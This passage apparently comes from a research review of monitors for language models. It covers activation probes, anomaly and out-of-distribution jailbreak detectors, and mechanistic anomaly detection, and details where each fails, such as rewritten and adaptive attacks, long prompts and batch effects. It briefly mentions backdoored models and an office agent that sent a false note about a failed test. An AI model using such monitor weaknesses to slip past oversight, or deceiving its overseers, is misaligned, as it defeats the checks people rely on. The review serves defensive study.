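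They trained probes on activations from Llama 3.3 70B and tested them on six outside collections, including medical notes, mental health conversations and logs of tool use. Each collection had equal numbers of high-stakes and low-stakes examples, so a probe could not score well just by recognising the source. The best probes ranked the examples about as well as monitors fine-tuned from language models with 8 to 12 billion weights. Performance did not collapse as it did in the work by Wang and colleagues. However, GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data, and leaving out ambiguous cases made the test easier.

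But at a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases, and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues concluded that neither was good enough to block replies on its own. They recommended using probes as a first filter that sends uncertain cases to a language model. Training the probe on as few as 32 examples from the data it would be used on improved its ranking of cases, and with more examples it outperformed the best language-model monitor that had received only written instructions.

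### Probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind faced related problems when it built probes to detect when users ask its Gemini models for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained the probes on about 3,200 mostly short examples, then tested them on long prompts, conversations with several turns, known jailbreaks, and attacks that a language model had rewritten to look innocent. The benign long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, because Gemini users can submit whole codebases.

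A probe that averages over all the tokens loses a short harmful request in so much text. An attention probe tries to avoid this by learning which tokens matter. Its simplest form gives the prompt the score

Σⱼ exp(q · yⱼ)(v · yⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(q · yⱼ),

where yⱼ is a processed version of token j's activations, q determines how much weight the token gets, and v determines its score. Suppose a prompt contains 100 harmful tokens, each with 150 times the weight of an ordinary token. They have 94% of the total weight in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, but less than 2% in one of 900,000.

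Kramár and colleagues therefore calculated this weighted average separately for every run of ten consecutive tokens and used the highest result, so each harmful token was averaged with only nine others at a time. The table compares this windowed probe with other probes and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model that they asked to classify each prompt.

| Monitor | Benign long prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
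|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 14.2% |
| Attention probe | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 35.5% |
| Windowed attention probe | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% |

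The running-average probe, a type that Anthropic's researchers had proposed for long prompts, missed few attacks here but flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about computer security. Training the attention probe on long prompts worked much better but made training 22 times as expensive. The windowed probe did nearly as well without training on any long prompts.

Kramár and colleagues summarise each monitor's performance in a weighted error rate, which was 2.6% for the windowed probe and 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probe needed less than a ten-thousandth of the compute. It missed 42.5% of the rewritten attacks, but its error rate is still low because false alarms on ordinary traffic count ten times as much as misses. That weighting suits a service in which attacks are rare, but it makes the error rate a poor measure of safety against a determined attacker. Using the probe and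 sending about 8% of prompts on to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than either monitor alone, though the uncertainty was large.

Google has used these findings to deploy probes in public versions of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues say their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor.

### Asking the model to classify first

If a model can recognise a harmful prompt when asked, developers could ask it before they read its activations. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) added an instruction after the user's prompt to classify the input as malicious or benign. They ran the probe on the activations at the end of the instruction, then discarded the instruction and let the model answer as usual. The instruction adds only 29 tokens of computation per prompt, because the model doesn't have to process the prompt again.

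They tested three models on 13 collections, nine of which contained malicious prompts, and again left out one whole collection at a time. Average AUROC rose by 0.038 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.032 on Gemma 4 12B, but only 0.006 on Qwen 3.5 9B, which had less room to improve. The instruction helped in 22 of the 27 combinations of model and malicious collection.

David and Fomin also varied the instruction. Asking the model to sort prompts into two unexplained classes, A and B, improved the ranking about as much as naming the real classes. Telling it only to read carefully had little effect on Llama. Gemma's activations offer a partial explanation for the improvement. The direction from benign to malicious prompts was quite different in each collection without an instruction, but these directions nearly lined up when the model was given a classification instruction. David and Fomin don't claim that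 the probe now detects harmfulness itself.

At a false positive rate of 1%, naming the real classes raised average recall across the nine collections from 31% to 51% on Llama, from 18% to 42% on Gemma and from 30% to 35% on Qwen. Using the labels A and B instead lowered average recall on Llama.

The probe still missed almost all the prompts in some collections. On Gemma, it had an AUROC of 0.92 for the password-extraction prompts in Mosscap but caught only 3.8% of them at this false positive rate. On Qwen, it caught 0.5%, down from 14.9% without the instruction. The tests covered only single chat prompts, not the tool logs or long conversations that a monitor for agents would have to read.

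### Training data or training objective?

A probe may fail on new data because its training examples were too narrow, or because its discriminative objective rewarded it only for separating those examples. To distinguish these causes, an experiment has to change either the examples or the objective and keep the other fixed.

Kramár and colleagues' two attention probes most clearly show the effect of changing the training data. The probes had the same design and objective, but the one trained without long prompts missed 87.9% of long attacks, while the one trained with them missed 1.3%. Results from McKenzie and colleagues, who added examples from each test collection, also suggest that changing the data helps.

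Wang and colleagues' probes can be compared more loosely with Fomin's, since both read the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Wang and colleagues trained on two collections, and recall on AdvBench was 15% or 42%, depending on which malicious collection they used. Fomin trained on 16, and recall was 91%. On HarmBench, recall rose from 8% or 29% to 43%. Much of this gain came from having similar examples in the training data. When Fomin left out AdvBench and HarmBench together, accuracy on the pair fell from 71% to 45%, even though thousands of jailbreaks and injections remained in the training data.

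Fomin also changed the objective while keeping the data fixed, replacing logistic regression with a generative classifier. This classifier finds the centre of the malicious activations and the centre of the benign ones, then assigns each new prompt to the nearer centre by Mahalanobis distance. Its average accuracy on collections left out of training was 76.0%, compared with 81.8% for logistic regression, so the discriminative objective was not the cause of the low average. The generative classifier raised fewer false alarms on all five benign collections, including the Enron emails, where its rate was 7% and logistic regression's was 17%. However, it caught only 34% of one set of injections hidden in emails, while logistic regression caught 71%.

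That result doesn't extend to anomaly detectors, because Fomin's alternative also learned from malicious examples. Feng and colleagues provide more direct evidence, described later. They tested both designs and varied the diversity of the training data.

The training examples and the discriminative objective explain only some of the failure. How the probe reads the activations, and what the model is doing at the time, can matter as much as the examples. The windowed probe and the ordinary attention probe were both discriminative and trained on the same short examples, but the windowed probe missed 3.0% of long attacks, compared with 87.9% for the ordinary one. The added instruction also improved detection without new training prompts or a new objective.

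None of these experiments measures how much each cause contributed, but they suggest that narrow data and poor ways of reading the activations explain more of the collapse than the discriminative objective does. The objective still makes narrow data more of a problem because, as with the discriminative classifiers that Li and colleagues tested, a probe that can sort its examples by phrasing has little left to learn from them.

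## Trust The Typical: flagging text unlike safe text

A probe trained on malicious prompts can learn the wording of those prompts and miss malicious prompts that are worded differently. Ganguly and colleagues built a detector, T3, that learns only from safe prompts and flags any text that is too unlike them. T3 beat every guard model by a wide margin on some benchmarks and lost on others. The benchmarks' design also makes it hard to know whether T3 was detecting harm.

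### The typical-set argument

Ganguly and colleagues argue that safe prompts, though varied, occupy a small part of the space in which a language model represents meaning. They call this part the typical set, a term from information theory for the outcomes that together make up nearly all of a distribution's probability. They also argue that an attacker has to depart from ordinary language to get past a model's safety training, and that this puts the attack outside the typical set. If they are right, a developer could catch new attacks by modelling safe text, without collecting examples of earlier attacks.

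As evidence, Trust The Typical converted 10,000 safe instructions into lists of 1,024 numbers and measured how far each list was from the average. The distances closely matched what theory predicts if the numbers are independent and each follows a bell curve, and 90% of the instructions lay in a thin shell around the average.

But a large and varied collection of harmful prompts would also form a thin shell, like the benign runs with 100 features described earlier, and that shell could overlap the safe one. The measurement supports the claim that safe text is concentrated, but it doesn't show that harmful text lies elsewhere, which a monitor also depends on.

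To support that claim, Ganguly and colleagues compared 10,000 safe texts with 2,000 toxic ones, which the Mahalanobis distance separated with an AUROC of 0.94. But in their later tests on six collections of toxic text, a Mahalanobis detector scored an AUROC of only 0.62 to 0.73.

### Counting neighbours

T3 extends *Forte* (2024), a method for detecting unusual images. It starts with about 40,000 safe prompts from Alpaca, Dolly and OpenAssistant, three public collections of instructions and conversations for AI assistants. Three text encoders, which are language models that summarise a text as a list of numbers, each map every prompt to a point in their own space. T3 scales each list to a vector of length 1, so the distance between two points depends only on the angle between them.

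For each encoder, T3 then compares m safe reference points, x₁ to xₘ, with n test points, y₁ to yₙ. It draws a ball around each point, B(xᵢ) or B(yⱼ), just large enough to reach that point's k-th nearest neighbour in its own set. Four features describe how the two sets of balls overlap.

| Feature of yⱼ | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Is the test point inside any reference ball? | 1 if yⱼ ∈ B(xᵢ) for some i, otherwise 0 |
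| Density | How many reference balls contain it? | (number of i with yⱼ ∈ B(xᵢ)) / km |
| Coverage | Does its own ball contain any reference point? | 1 if xᵢ ∈ B(yⱼ) for some i, otherwise 0 |
| Recall | What share of the reference points does its own ball contain? | (number of i with xᵢ ∈ B(yⱼ)) / m |

The last feature differs from a monitor's recall on harmful cases, so "neighbour recall" is a clearer name for it. Precision is 1 exactly when density is above zero, and coverage is 1 exactly when neighbour recall is above zero. Each encoder therefore gives two measurements and a yes-or-no version of each.

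Suppose k = 1 and four safe prompts lie on a line at 0, 2, 5 and 6. Their balls run from −2 to 2, from 0 to 4, from 4 to 6 and from 5 to 7. A new prompt at 1 lies inside two of the four balls, so its precision is 1 and its density is 0.5. A strange prompt at 20 lies inside none, so both features are 0.

Computing four features with each of three encoders gives 12 numbers per prompt. The developers split the safe collection into halves, compute these numbers by comparing one half with the other, and fit one of two models to the results. A Gaussian mixture describes the numbers as a blend of up to 64 bell-shaped clusters and gives high scores to prompts whose numbers are improbable under that blend. A one-class support vector machine (SVM) draws a boundary around most of the safe examples and scores each prompt by which side it falls on and how far it is from the boundary. Neither model uses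 harmful examples.

T3 doesn't need many safe ones either. With 1,000 of them, its AUROC was already about 0.9 on most of the benchmarks.

### Results on toxic text

T3 did best on offensive posts and comments. With the one-class SVM, its reported FPR@95 was 2.0% on OffensEval and 3.5% on Davidson, two collections of social media posts. Ganguly and colleagues compare this with 75.2% and 61.7% for the guard model DuoGuard, which they call "the best baseline". But two other rivals did better than DuoGuard, the guard model PolyGuard and the Perspective API, an online service that scores text for toxicity.

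| Benchmark | T3 with one-class SVM | DuoGuard | PolyGuard | Perspective API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | 2.0% | 75.2% | 53.2% | 51.7% |
| Davidson | 3.5% | 61.7% | 22.2% | 10.7% |
| HatEval | 4.1% | 81.2% | 25.9% | 40.7% |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 16.7% | 91.1% | 53.8% | 51.1% |
| HASOC | 18.6% | 82.3% | 52.1% | 40.6% |
| CivilComments | 17.2% | 67.4% | 54.5% | 14.1% |

Compared with the best rival on each benchmark, T3's figure is 26 times lower on OffensEval, 6 times lower on HatEval and 2 to 3 times lower on three others. On CivilComments, the Perspective API did slightly better than T3. These results are good, but most fall short of the 10- to 40-fold reduction that Ganguly and colleagues claim.

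Trust The Typical also reports an FPR@95 of 100% for several guard models on every one of these benchmarks, but this is largely an artefact of their binary output. A guard model that answers only "safe" or "unsafe" has a single useful threshold. If its true positive rate at that threshold is below 95%, it can reach 95% only by giving every text the same label, which makes its false positive rate 100%. Llama Guard, one of these models, improved when Ganguly and colleagues used its probability of "safe" as a score, although it stayed well behind T3 on toxic text.

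The reported FPR@95 percentages probably don't measure what the paper defines, which is a share of the safe texts. In one test with 250 safe texts and 46 harmful ones, Ganguly and colleagues reported 4.35%. That matches 2 out of 46 but no whole number out of 250. In another test, they reported 22.17%, which matches 133 of the 600 harmful texts but no whole number of the 1,500 safe ones. They seem to have calculated the share of harmful texts missed when 95% of safe texts pass.

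If so, T3 missed 2.0% of the OffensEval posts at a false positive rate of 5%. The comparisons between monitors still hold, because the same calculation presumably applies to all of them. But that false positive rate is too high for a service where harmful conversations are rare.

The choice of encoder also mattered more than Ganguly and colleagues suggest when they say that T3's performance "remained strong" with other encoders. When they repeated the toxicity tests with an encoder of 4 billion weights, T3's reported FPR@95 with the one-class SVM rose from 2.0% to 41.1% on OffensEval and from 3.5% to 22.7% on Davidson. An encoder with 8 billion weights did little better. T3 still beat the other anomaly detectors in those tests, but a developer couldn't assume that a larger encoder would improve it.

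### Harmful requests in plain words

Toxic posts contain slurs and insults that rarely appear in instructions to an assistant, but a request for help with a crime may be short, polite and grammatical. T3's results were much less consistent on collections of such requests. The last two columns of the next table give the lower of the figures for T3's two versions and the lowest figure among the guard models and online services.

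| Benchmark | AUROC, T3 with mixture | AUROC, T3 with SVM | AUROC, best rival | Reported FPR@95, T3 | Reported FPR@95, best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 15.8% | 66.5% |
| JailbreakBench | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 45.4% | 66.9% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 59.0% | 78.0% |
| HarmBench | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 58.5% | 36.0% |
| BeaverTails | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.85 | 78.5% | 72.7% |
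| XSTest | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.84 | 81.4% | 73.8% |

T3 was clearly better on AdvBench and JailbreakBench but clearly worse on HarmBench, BeaverTails and XSTest. The best rival on HarmBench was Llama Guard with probabilities as scores. Ganguly and colleagues nonetheless call PolyGuard the strongest baseline on these six collections in their discussion, with a figure above 64% on each.

Simpler detectors test the typical-set argument more directly. Ganguly and colleagues also tried the plain Mahalanobis distance on the same requests. Its AUROC was between 0.22 and 0.27 on AdvBench, BeaverTails, MaliciousInstruct and XSTest, far below chance. By this measure, the harmful requests were more typical than the safe prompts.

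This is similar to what happened when density models rated pictures of house numbers as more likely than the photographs they were trained on. One plausible explanation is that the safe collections mix many topics and formats, while the harmful collections contain mostly short requests of a few similar kinds. T3 may do better than the Mahalanobis distance because the models it fits to its neighbour counts can flag prompts that are unusually central as well as those that are unusually remote. But it could still miss a plainly worded harmful request that is neither.

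Ganguly and colleagues reply with a test on HILL, a jailbreak method whose prompts are meant to look like innocent educational questions. After learning from 1,250 safe prompts in Dolly, T3 had an AUROC of 0.98 on these prompts. This is some evidence that attacks made to look ordinary can still be detected. However, the test used only 46 attacks, all from one method, and compared them with 250 safe prompts that also came from Dolly. T3 could have succeeded by detecting the style that the attacks share. To rule this out, researchers would need to test T3 on harmless questions written in the same style.

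### Harm or source?

Most of T3's other tests have the same weakness, because the safe and harmful texts come from different collections. The safe texts are mainly what people write to AI assistants, while OffensEval consists of social media posts. A monitor that could only distinguish posts from instructions would get a nearly perfect score. Fomin had already found that a classifier can usually identify a prompt's source. A better test would score the inoffensive posts from the same collections and count the false alarms.

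The same doubt applies to T3's success in specialised fields. On requests that broke rules about computer code or human resources, its AUROC was above 0.995 and its reported FPR@95 was below 1%, although it had learned only from general prompts. But the safe prompts in this test were also general, so T3 could have been detecting code in general rather than harmful code. CIDER, a simple nearest-neighbour detector, also did better on the code requests (AUROC 0.89) than on any of the six toxicity benchmarks.

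Ganguly and colleagues describe a case in which detectors can tell texts apart by subject matter alone. When the safe texts are mathematics problems and the others are about philosophy, literature or cooking, nearly every detector separates them almost perfectly. This is useful for keeping a mathematics tutor on its subject, but a text flagged this way, such as a recipe, need not be harmful.

The results across languages are also hard to interpret. On toxic prompts in 14 languages, T3's AUROC with the one-class SVM stayed between 0.977 and 0.982, while DuoGuard's ranged from 0.825 to 0.993 and was higher than T3's in German, English, Spanish, French and Chinese. Ganguly and colleagues conclude that harmful content leaves the same geometric trace in every language, but a detector that had learned English could also flag Japanese text because of its language, even if the text was harmless.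 Feng and colleagues found that a monitor with a Mahalanobis detector flagged 98% of harmless conversations translated into Swahili.

T3 may not have learned only English. The paper describes a single model trained on English text, but its appendix lists a different safe set for the language tests, consisting of 30,000 prompts from OpenAssistant. That collection includes many languages, and the appendix doesn't mention restricting it to English.

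An appendix also reports a test on WildGuardMix. This collection contains both harmful and harmless prompts, but Ganguly and colleagues again took the safe half from their usual collections. They also counted a WildGuardMix prompt as harmful if it was labelled "harmful" or if it was written in the style of an attack, whatever it asked for. T3 would therefore be scored as correct for flagging a harmless request in that style, while a guard model that let it pass would be scored as wrong.

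T3 did best on this test, with an AUROC of 0.89 and a reported FPR@95 of 36.6% on the human-labelled prompts. CIDER came second, at 0.79 and 59.9%, ahead of all the guard models in the comparison. CIDER's lead over the guard models would be surprising if the test mainly measured an understanding of harm, but less so if recognising unfamiliar material improves the score.

Two experiments drew their safe and harmful text from the same source. One used hh-rlhf, a collection of paired replies in which people marked the one they preferred. It treated the preferred replies as safe and the rejected ones as harmful, and no method did much better than chance at telling them apart. This isn't strong evidence against T3, since a rejected reply may be harmless and the two replies may differ by only a few words. Ganguly and colleagues blame the result on the safe half, which contains lists of profanities,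 and conclude that T3 needs carefully chosen safe examples.

Yet the appendix lists a fourth source of safe prompts for the main toxicity and jailbreak tests, hh-rlhf, which supplied a quarter of the total. The main text mentions only the other three and says that the safe data contain nothing harmful or toxic. If the appendix is right, T3 was trained to accept some text of the kind it was supposed to flag.

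The other same-source experiment, on OR-Bench, is more informative. OR-Bench contains safe prompts that language models often refuse by mistake, along with toxic prompts that they should refuse. With the Gaussian mixture, T3's reported FPR@95 was 22.2%, worse than Llama Guard's 14.8%. With the one-class SVM, T3's AUROC was 0.934, almost the same as DuoGuard's 0.931. T3's large lead disappeared even though T3 had learned from 3,500 of OR-Bench's own safe prompts. Ganguly and colleagues attribute Llama Guard's result to overfitting to this benchmark, but their only evidence is that model's weaker results elsewhere.

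Learning from OR-Bench prompts also changes what the test measures. The experiment shows that T3 can handle these awkward but harmless prompts once it has thousands of similar examples. It doesn't show how often a detector fitted to general text would flag them, which a company deciding whether to deploy T3 would want to know.

Ganguly and colleagues also had a language model write a safety analysis of each OR-Bench prompt and placed it before the prompt. Adding the analysis resembles adding the instruction that improved David and Fomin's probes, but it lowered AUROC from 0.934 to 0.858. Ganguly and colleagues suspect that the safety labels in the analyses moved borderline but safe prompts closer to harmful ones.

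### The other prompts in the batch

Precision and density compare a test prompt only with the safe collection. Coverage and neighbour recall also depend on the other prompts in the test batch, which determine the size of the ball around each test prompt.

In the earlier example, suppose the strange prompt at 20 arrives with ordinary prompts at 1 and 3.5. Its nearest neighbour in the batch is 16.5 units away, so its ball is large enough to contain the safe prompts at 5 and 6. The strange prompt's neighbour recall is 0.5, the same as for the ordinary prompt at 1. If a second strange prompt arrives at 21, the ball around 20 shrinks to a radius of 1 and contains no safe prompts, so the coverage and neighbour recall of the prompt at 20 fall to 0.

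The equal scores in the smaller batch illustrate a general problem. If all the prompts in a batch except the one being tested are safe and come from the same distribution as the reference prompts, a reference prompt is as likely as another prompt in the batch to be near any given point, however remote. For a batch of n prompts, neighbour recall therefore averages k/n wherever the test prompt is. Ganguly and colleagues use this symmetry to prove that safe prompts average k/n, but it applies equally to a single harmful prompt in otherwise ordinary traffic. Coverage and neighbour recall therefore cannot show whether such a prompt is unusual.

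Coverage and neighbour recall also contribute most to T3's results. Ganguly and colleagues tested the two pairs of features separately on four benchmarks. They reported an FPR@95 of 21% to 35% with precision and density alone, 0.1% to 4% with coverage and neighbour recall alone, and 0.1% to 1.6% with all four. A benchmark supplies many harmful texts of the same kind, and their poster describes computing the test statistics on a mixture of safe and unsafe text. The precision and density figures are therefore a better guide to how T3 would do on one harmful prompt among thousands of ordinary ones.

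The theory behind T3 also mostly concerns batches. If safe and harmful prompts cover the same region but some kinds are more common in one class, and every test prompt is harmful, the average coverage in large samples is

1 − E[exp(−λk·r(y))],

where r(y) is the density of safe prompts at y divided by the density of harmful ones, λ is m/n, and E is the average over harmful prompts. This is always lower than the value for safe prompts, 1 − exp(−λk). Suppose λ and k are both 1, and r is 0.5 for half the harmful prompts and 1.5 for the other half. Average coverage is then 59%, compared with 63% for safe prompts. Over thousands of prompts, this difference would show that something had changed. For a single prompt, coverage is either 0 or 1, and neither value reveals much about whether it is harmful.

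Ganguly and colleagues added T3 to vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, so that it could check replies while a model was still writing them. T3 scored partial replies about every 20 tokens, in batches of 32, and could stop any that it flagged. Generation took 1.5% longer with 500 prompts and 6.0% longer with 5,000, so the "less than 6%" in the abstract is slightly too low. They tested this on a model with only 125 million weights, about a fifth as many as the largest encoder, because a fast model leaves the monitor less time for each check.

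This experiment measured running time but not accuracy, so it doesn't show how well T3 works on small and changing batches. The detector had learned from 1,000 safe instructions. If the developers split them into halves as usual, the average neighbour recall of safe text rose from k/500 when they fitted the detector to k/32 when they used it, an increase of about 16-fold without any change in the text. When too few replies are ready, the system either waits or checks a smaller batch, which changes the features again.

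Developers could keep the features stable by comparing each new reply with the same stored batch of safe texts. But every other text in the batch would then be safe, so coverage and neighbour recall would again carry no information about the new reply.

This kind of comparison can work better on whole batches of prompts. *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* proposes testing whether a group of incoming prompts differs in distribution from benign traffic. The test uses the model's activations and needs only a reference sample without attacks. It also identifies the features responsible for the difference, which could help an investigator find the suspicious prompts. The test is better suited to catching an attacker who sends many related prompts than one who needs a single answer.

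### Other jailbreak detectors of this kind

Several other groups have treated jailbreak detection as a search for out-of-distribution inputs. *JailDAM* (Nian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) did so for models that read both text and images. The developers had GPT-4o turn written safety policies into lists of unsafe concepts, such as data breaches and biometric leaks for "privacy violence". An encoder then measures how closely each safe input matches every concept. The developers use these measurements to train an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and tries to reconstruct it. The monitor raises an alarm if the autoencoder reconstructs a new input poorly.

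JailDAM needs no examples of attacks, but it relies on a list of harmful concepts as well as on safe text. These concepts determine which features the autoencoder sees, so a harm that none of them captures may not stand out. Nian and colleagues try to reduce this problem by updating the list during use. When an input matches none of the concepts well, the system replaces the least-used concept with a representation of what the list missed. They report state-of-the-art detection on several benchmarks of image-and-text jailbreaks. But an unfamiliar input isn't necessarily an attack, and the system updates the list without anyone checking whether it is one.

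Feng and colleagues also cite a 2026 paper by Liang and colleagues on unseen jailbreaks of vision-language models as an example of this approach. They note that earlier work on OOD detection for safety has focused almost entirely on jailbreaks and hidden triggers, leaving out failures such as deception and sycophancy.

Tint (2025), in *PROOD*, notes that OOD detectors often perform poorly on prompts that look harmless or whose meaning depends on context. He proposes examining the model's reply together with the prompt, much as Anthropic did with its exchange classifier, because a request that resembles ordinary text may still lead to an unusual reply.

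*Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) uses FrameShield, an anomaly detector that works on activations, to detect concealed jailbreaks. FrameShield was about as accurate on attacks whose goals were absent from its calibration data as on attacks with familiar goals. This is encouraging, but it doesn't measure false alarms on new kinds of harmless request.

*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2026) addresses those false alarms by using malicious examples as well as benign ones. It learns a projection of the model's activations that separates the two as far as possible, then scores inputs with distance measures from anomaly detection, either Mahalanobis distances or nearest neighbours. This is meant to distinguish malicious intent from a mere change in the kind of input. The method achieved state-of-the-art results on types of attack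 absent from its training data, but it again requires developers to collect examples of harm.

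## Mechanistic anomaly detection: flagging unusual internal processing

Detectors such as T3 flag text that looks unusual, so they can raise alarms over harmless novelties and miss harm in ordinary words. In *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), an informal research plan from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Paul Christiano instead proposed flagging an output if the model arrived at it in an unusual way, even if the input and output both look ordinary. An unfamiliar request would then raise no alarm as long as the model handled it by its normal means.

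Mechanistic anomaly detection could help with the office agent that emailed a colleague a false note about a failed test. The agent used the same tool, data and destination as an honest agent would. But if the model does something different internally when it writes a false note, this kind of monitor might still catch it.

### The normal reason for an output

In Christiano's example, a diamond sits in a vault full of cameras, and an AI predicts what the cameras will show. The owner wants to know whether the diamond will stay in the vault. If a thief swaps it for a good replica, the AI will predict the same images as if the diamond were still there. To train a harm classifier, the owner would need labelled examples of thefts that fooled the cameras, and nobody could label those by looking at the images.

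The owner can more easily collect trusted cases, in which the diamond appears to be safe and really is. Developers would then look for an explanation, in terms of the model's weights, of why it predicts an undisturbed diamond in these cases. The explanation might be that the model represents a stable object that keeps reflecting light into the cameras. For each new prediction, developers would check whether this explanation still applies, without needing to imagine the theft in advance. The explanation fails for the replica, where the images match only because the thief copied the diamond's appearance.

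Most behaviour has several causes, so Christiano suggested a cautious rule. Suppose reason k accounts for a share pₖ of the trusted behaviour, and the developers are confident that bad reasons account for at most a share ε. A set S of reasons is "plausibly good" if

Σₖ∈S pₖ ≥ 1 − ε.

The monitor raises an alarm if some plausibly good set fails to explain the new output.

Suppose the diamond appears safe 70% of the time because nobody tries to steal it, 29.9% because a guard stops the thief and 0.1% because somebody has tampered with the cameras. If ε is 1%, every plausibly good set must include the first two reasons but can leave out tampering, so only tampering causes an alarm. If thieves are rarer and the guard accounts for only 0.5%, a plausibly good set can leave out the guard too. The alarm is then the same when the guard stops a thief as when somebody tampers with the cameras.

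Christiano considered false alarms of this kind a severe problem, because an AI may find a good solution that doesn't appear in the trusted data. He suggested, as one remedy, adding another sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. If the diamond is still there, its presence explains both the camera images and the plate's reading, however the AI protected it, whereas a thief would have to fake each separately. Without some such remedy, a monitor that flags unusual processing can still raise false alarms about harmless behaviour, as can one that flags unusual inputs.

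ARC acknowledged that the plan also lacked a workable definition of an explanation. Researchers who have tried the idea on language models have mostly used statistics of the activations instead. Many have tested it on models with backdoors, which behave differently when a hidden trigger appears in the prompt. Christiano recommended this test because researchers know which prompts contain the trigger, so they can easily check whether a monitor flags them.

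### Alice and Bob

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) describes a broader test at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. The researchers fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on questions about subjects such as arithmetic, science and cities. Each prompt named a character, and the models learned to answer correctly for "Alice" and to follow a faulty rule for "Bob".

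Suppose Bob checks a sum by looking only at its last digit. Asked whether 123 + 45 = 168, Alice and Bob both say yes. Asked whether it equals 178, Alice says no and Bob still says yes. Bob's first answer is correct, but he reaches it differently from Alice.

The researchers used 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. They fitted each detector to trusted prompts, which combined easy questions (the bottom quarter for difficulty) with four of the Alice-like names. They then tested it on new, hard questions (the top quarter) with the other twelve Alice-like names and twelve of the Bob-like ones. A good detector would score the Bob prompts as more anomalous than the Alice prompts.

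This resembles the position of a developer who can check a model's work on easy questions but not on hard ones. It is also a demanding test for an anomaly detector. Even the normal test prompts are out-of-distribution, so a detector can't succeed just by flagging whatever is unfamiliar.

### Features and scores

The simplest detector uses the Mahalanobis distance of a prompt's activations from the trusted average, calculated separately for each layer. The square of this distance is a sum over the independent directions in which the trusted activations vary:

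D(x)² = Σᵢ dᵢ² / λᵢ,

where dᵢ is how far the prompt deviates in direction i and λᵢ is the trusted variance in that direction. Directions in which the trusted prompts hardly vary can therefore dominate the score. This may cause false alarms if hard questions vary in ways that easy ones don't.

Another score, the local outlier factor, compares the density of points around a given point with the density around its nearest neighbours. If the nearest trusted prompts are about 0.1 units apart, a new prompt 1 unit away from them scores roughly 10. If they are about 1 unit apart, the new prompt scores roughly 1, which is normal. The Mahalanobis distance instead applies the same scale to the whole trusted set.

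Johnston and colleagues also looked for features closer to the reasons for an answer. For each attention head, a part of the model that moves information between tokens, they estimated

eₕ ≈ (āₕ − aₕ) · gₕ.

Here aₕ is the head's output, āₕ is its average output, and the gradient gₕ measures how sensitive the model's preference for "Yes" over "No" is to aₕ. The result approximates how much that preference would change if the head produced its average output instead. A similar feature measures how strongly changes inside the model would disrupt a probe that predicts the model's answer.

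The table gives AUROC averaged over the tasks.

| What the detector reads | How it scores a prompt | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Activations | Local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Effect of each head on the answer | Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Effect of each head on the answer | Local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
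| Effect of changes on a probe | Mahalanobis distance | 0.846 | 0.652 |
| Effect of changes on a probe | Local outlier factor | 0.852 | 0.737 |
| Features from a sparse autoencoder | Number never active on trusted prompts | not reported | 0.737 |
| Change in the answer after rephrasing | Size of the change | 0.506 | not reported |

### Nearly perfect on some tasks, chance on others

The averages hide large differences between tasks. The next table gives AUROC by task for detectors that read activations, with scores combined across layers.

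| Task | Llama, Mahalanobis distance | Llama, local outlier factor | Mistral, local outlier factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Subtraction | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Multiplication | 1.000 | 0.919 | 0.993 |
| Modular addition | 0.964 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Squaring | 1.000 | 0.915 | not reported |
| Populations of cities | 0.491 | 0.581 | 0.987 |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.517 | 0.583 | 0.846 |
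| Sentiment of a text | 0.541 | 0.488 | 0.658 |
| Science questions | 0.365 | 0.572 | 0.619 |
| Whether one statement follows from another | 0.532 | 0.558 | 0.513 |

Llama's average of 0.741 for the Mahalanobis distance combines 0.993 on arithmetic with 0.489 on everything else, so it describes neither group.

The detectors did poorly on some tasks because there was no faulty processing to detect. Johnston and colleagues found that Llama never properly learned Bob's rule for the science and hemisphere questions. The average includes these tasks, and without them it rises to 0.816. In one place but not in another, the paper also lists the inference task (the last row) as a failure to learn, and leaving it out too gives 0.857. The population and sentiment tasks are clearer failures of detection, because Llama did learn to answer differently for Bob.

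The shift from easy to hard questions was also far larger than intended in two tasks. On the science questions, the correct answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones. The population task had a similar reversal. A normal answer to a hard question could therefore look very different from the trusted answers. This may be why the Mahalanobis distance did worse than chance on the science questions with Llama, though Mistral's detector scored 0.987 on the population task, which had the same problem.

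Even a perfect AUROC here would not guarantee a usable monitor. A developer with only easy trusted cases would have to set the threshold using those, and the monitor might then flag nearly every hard question. The results don't include false positive rates at such a threshold.

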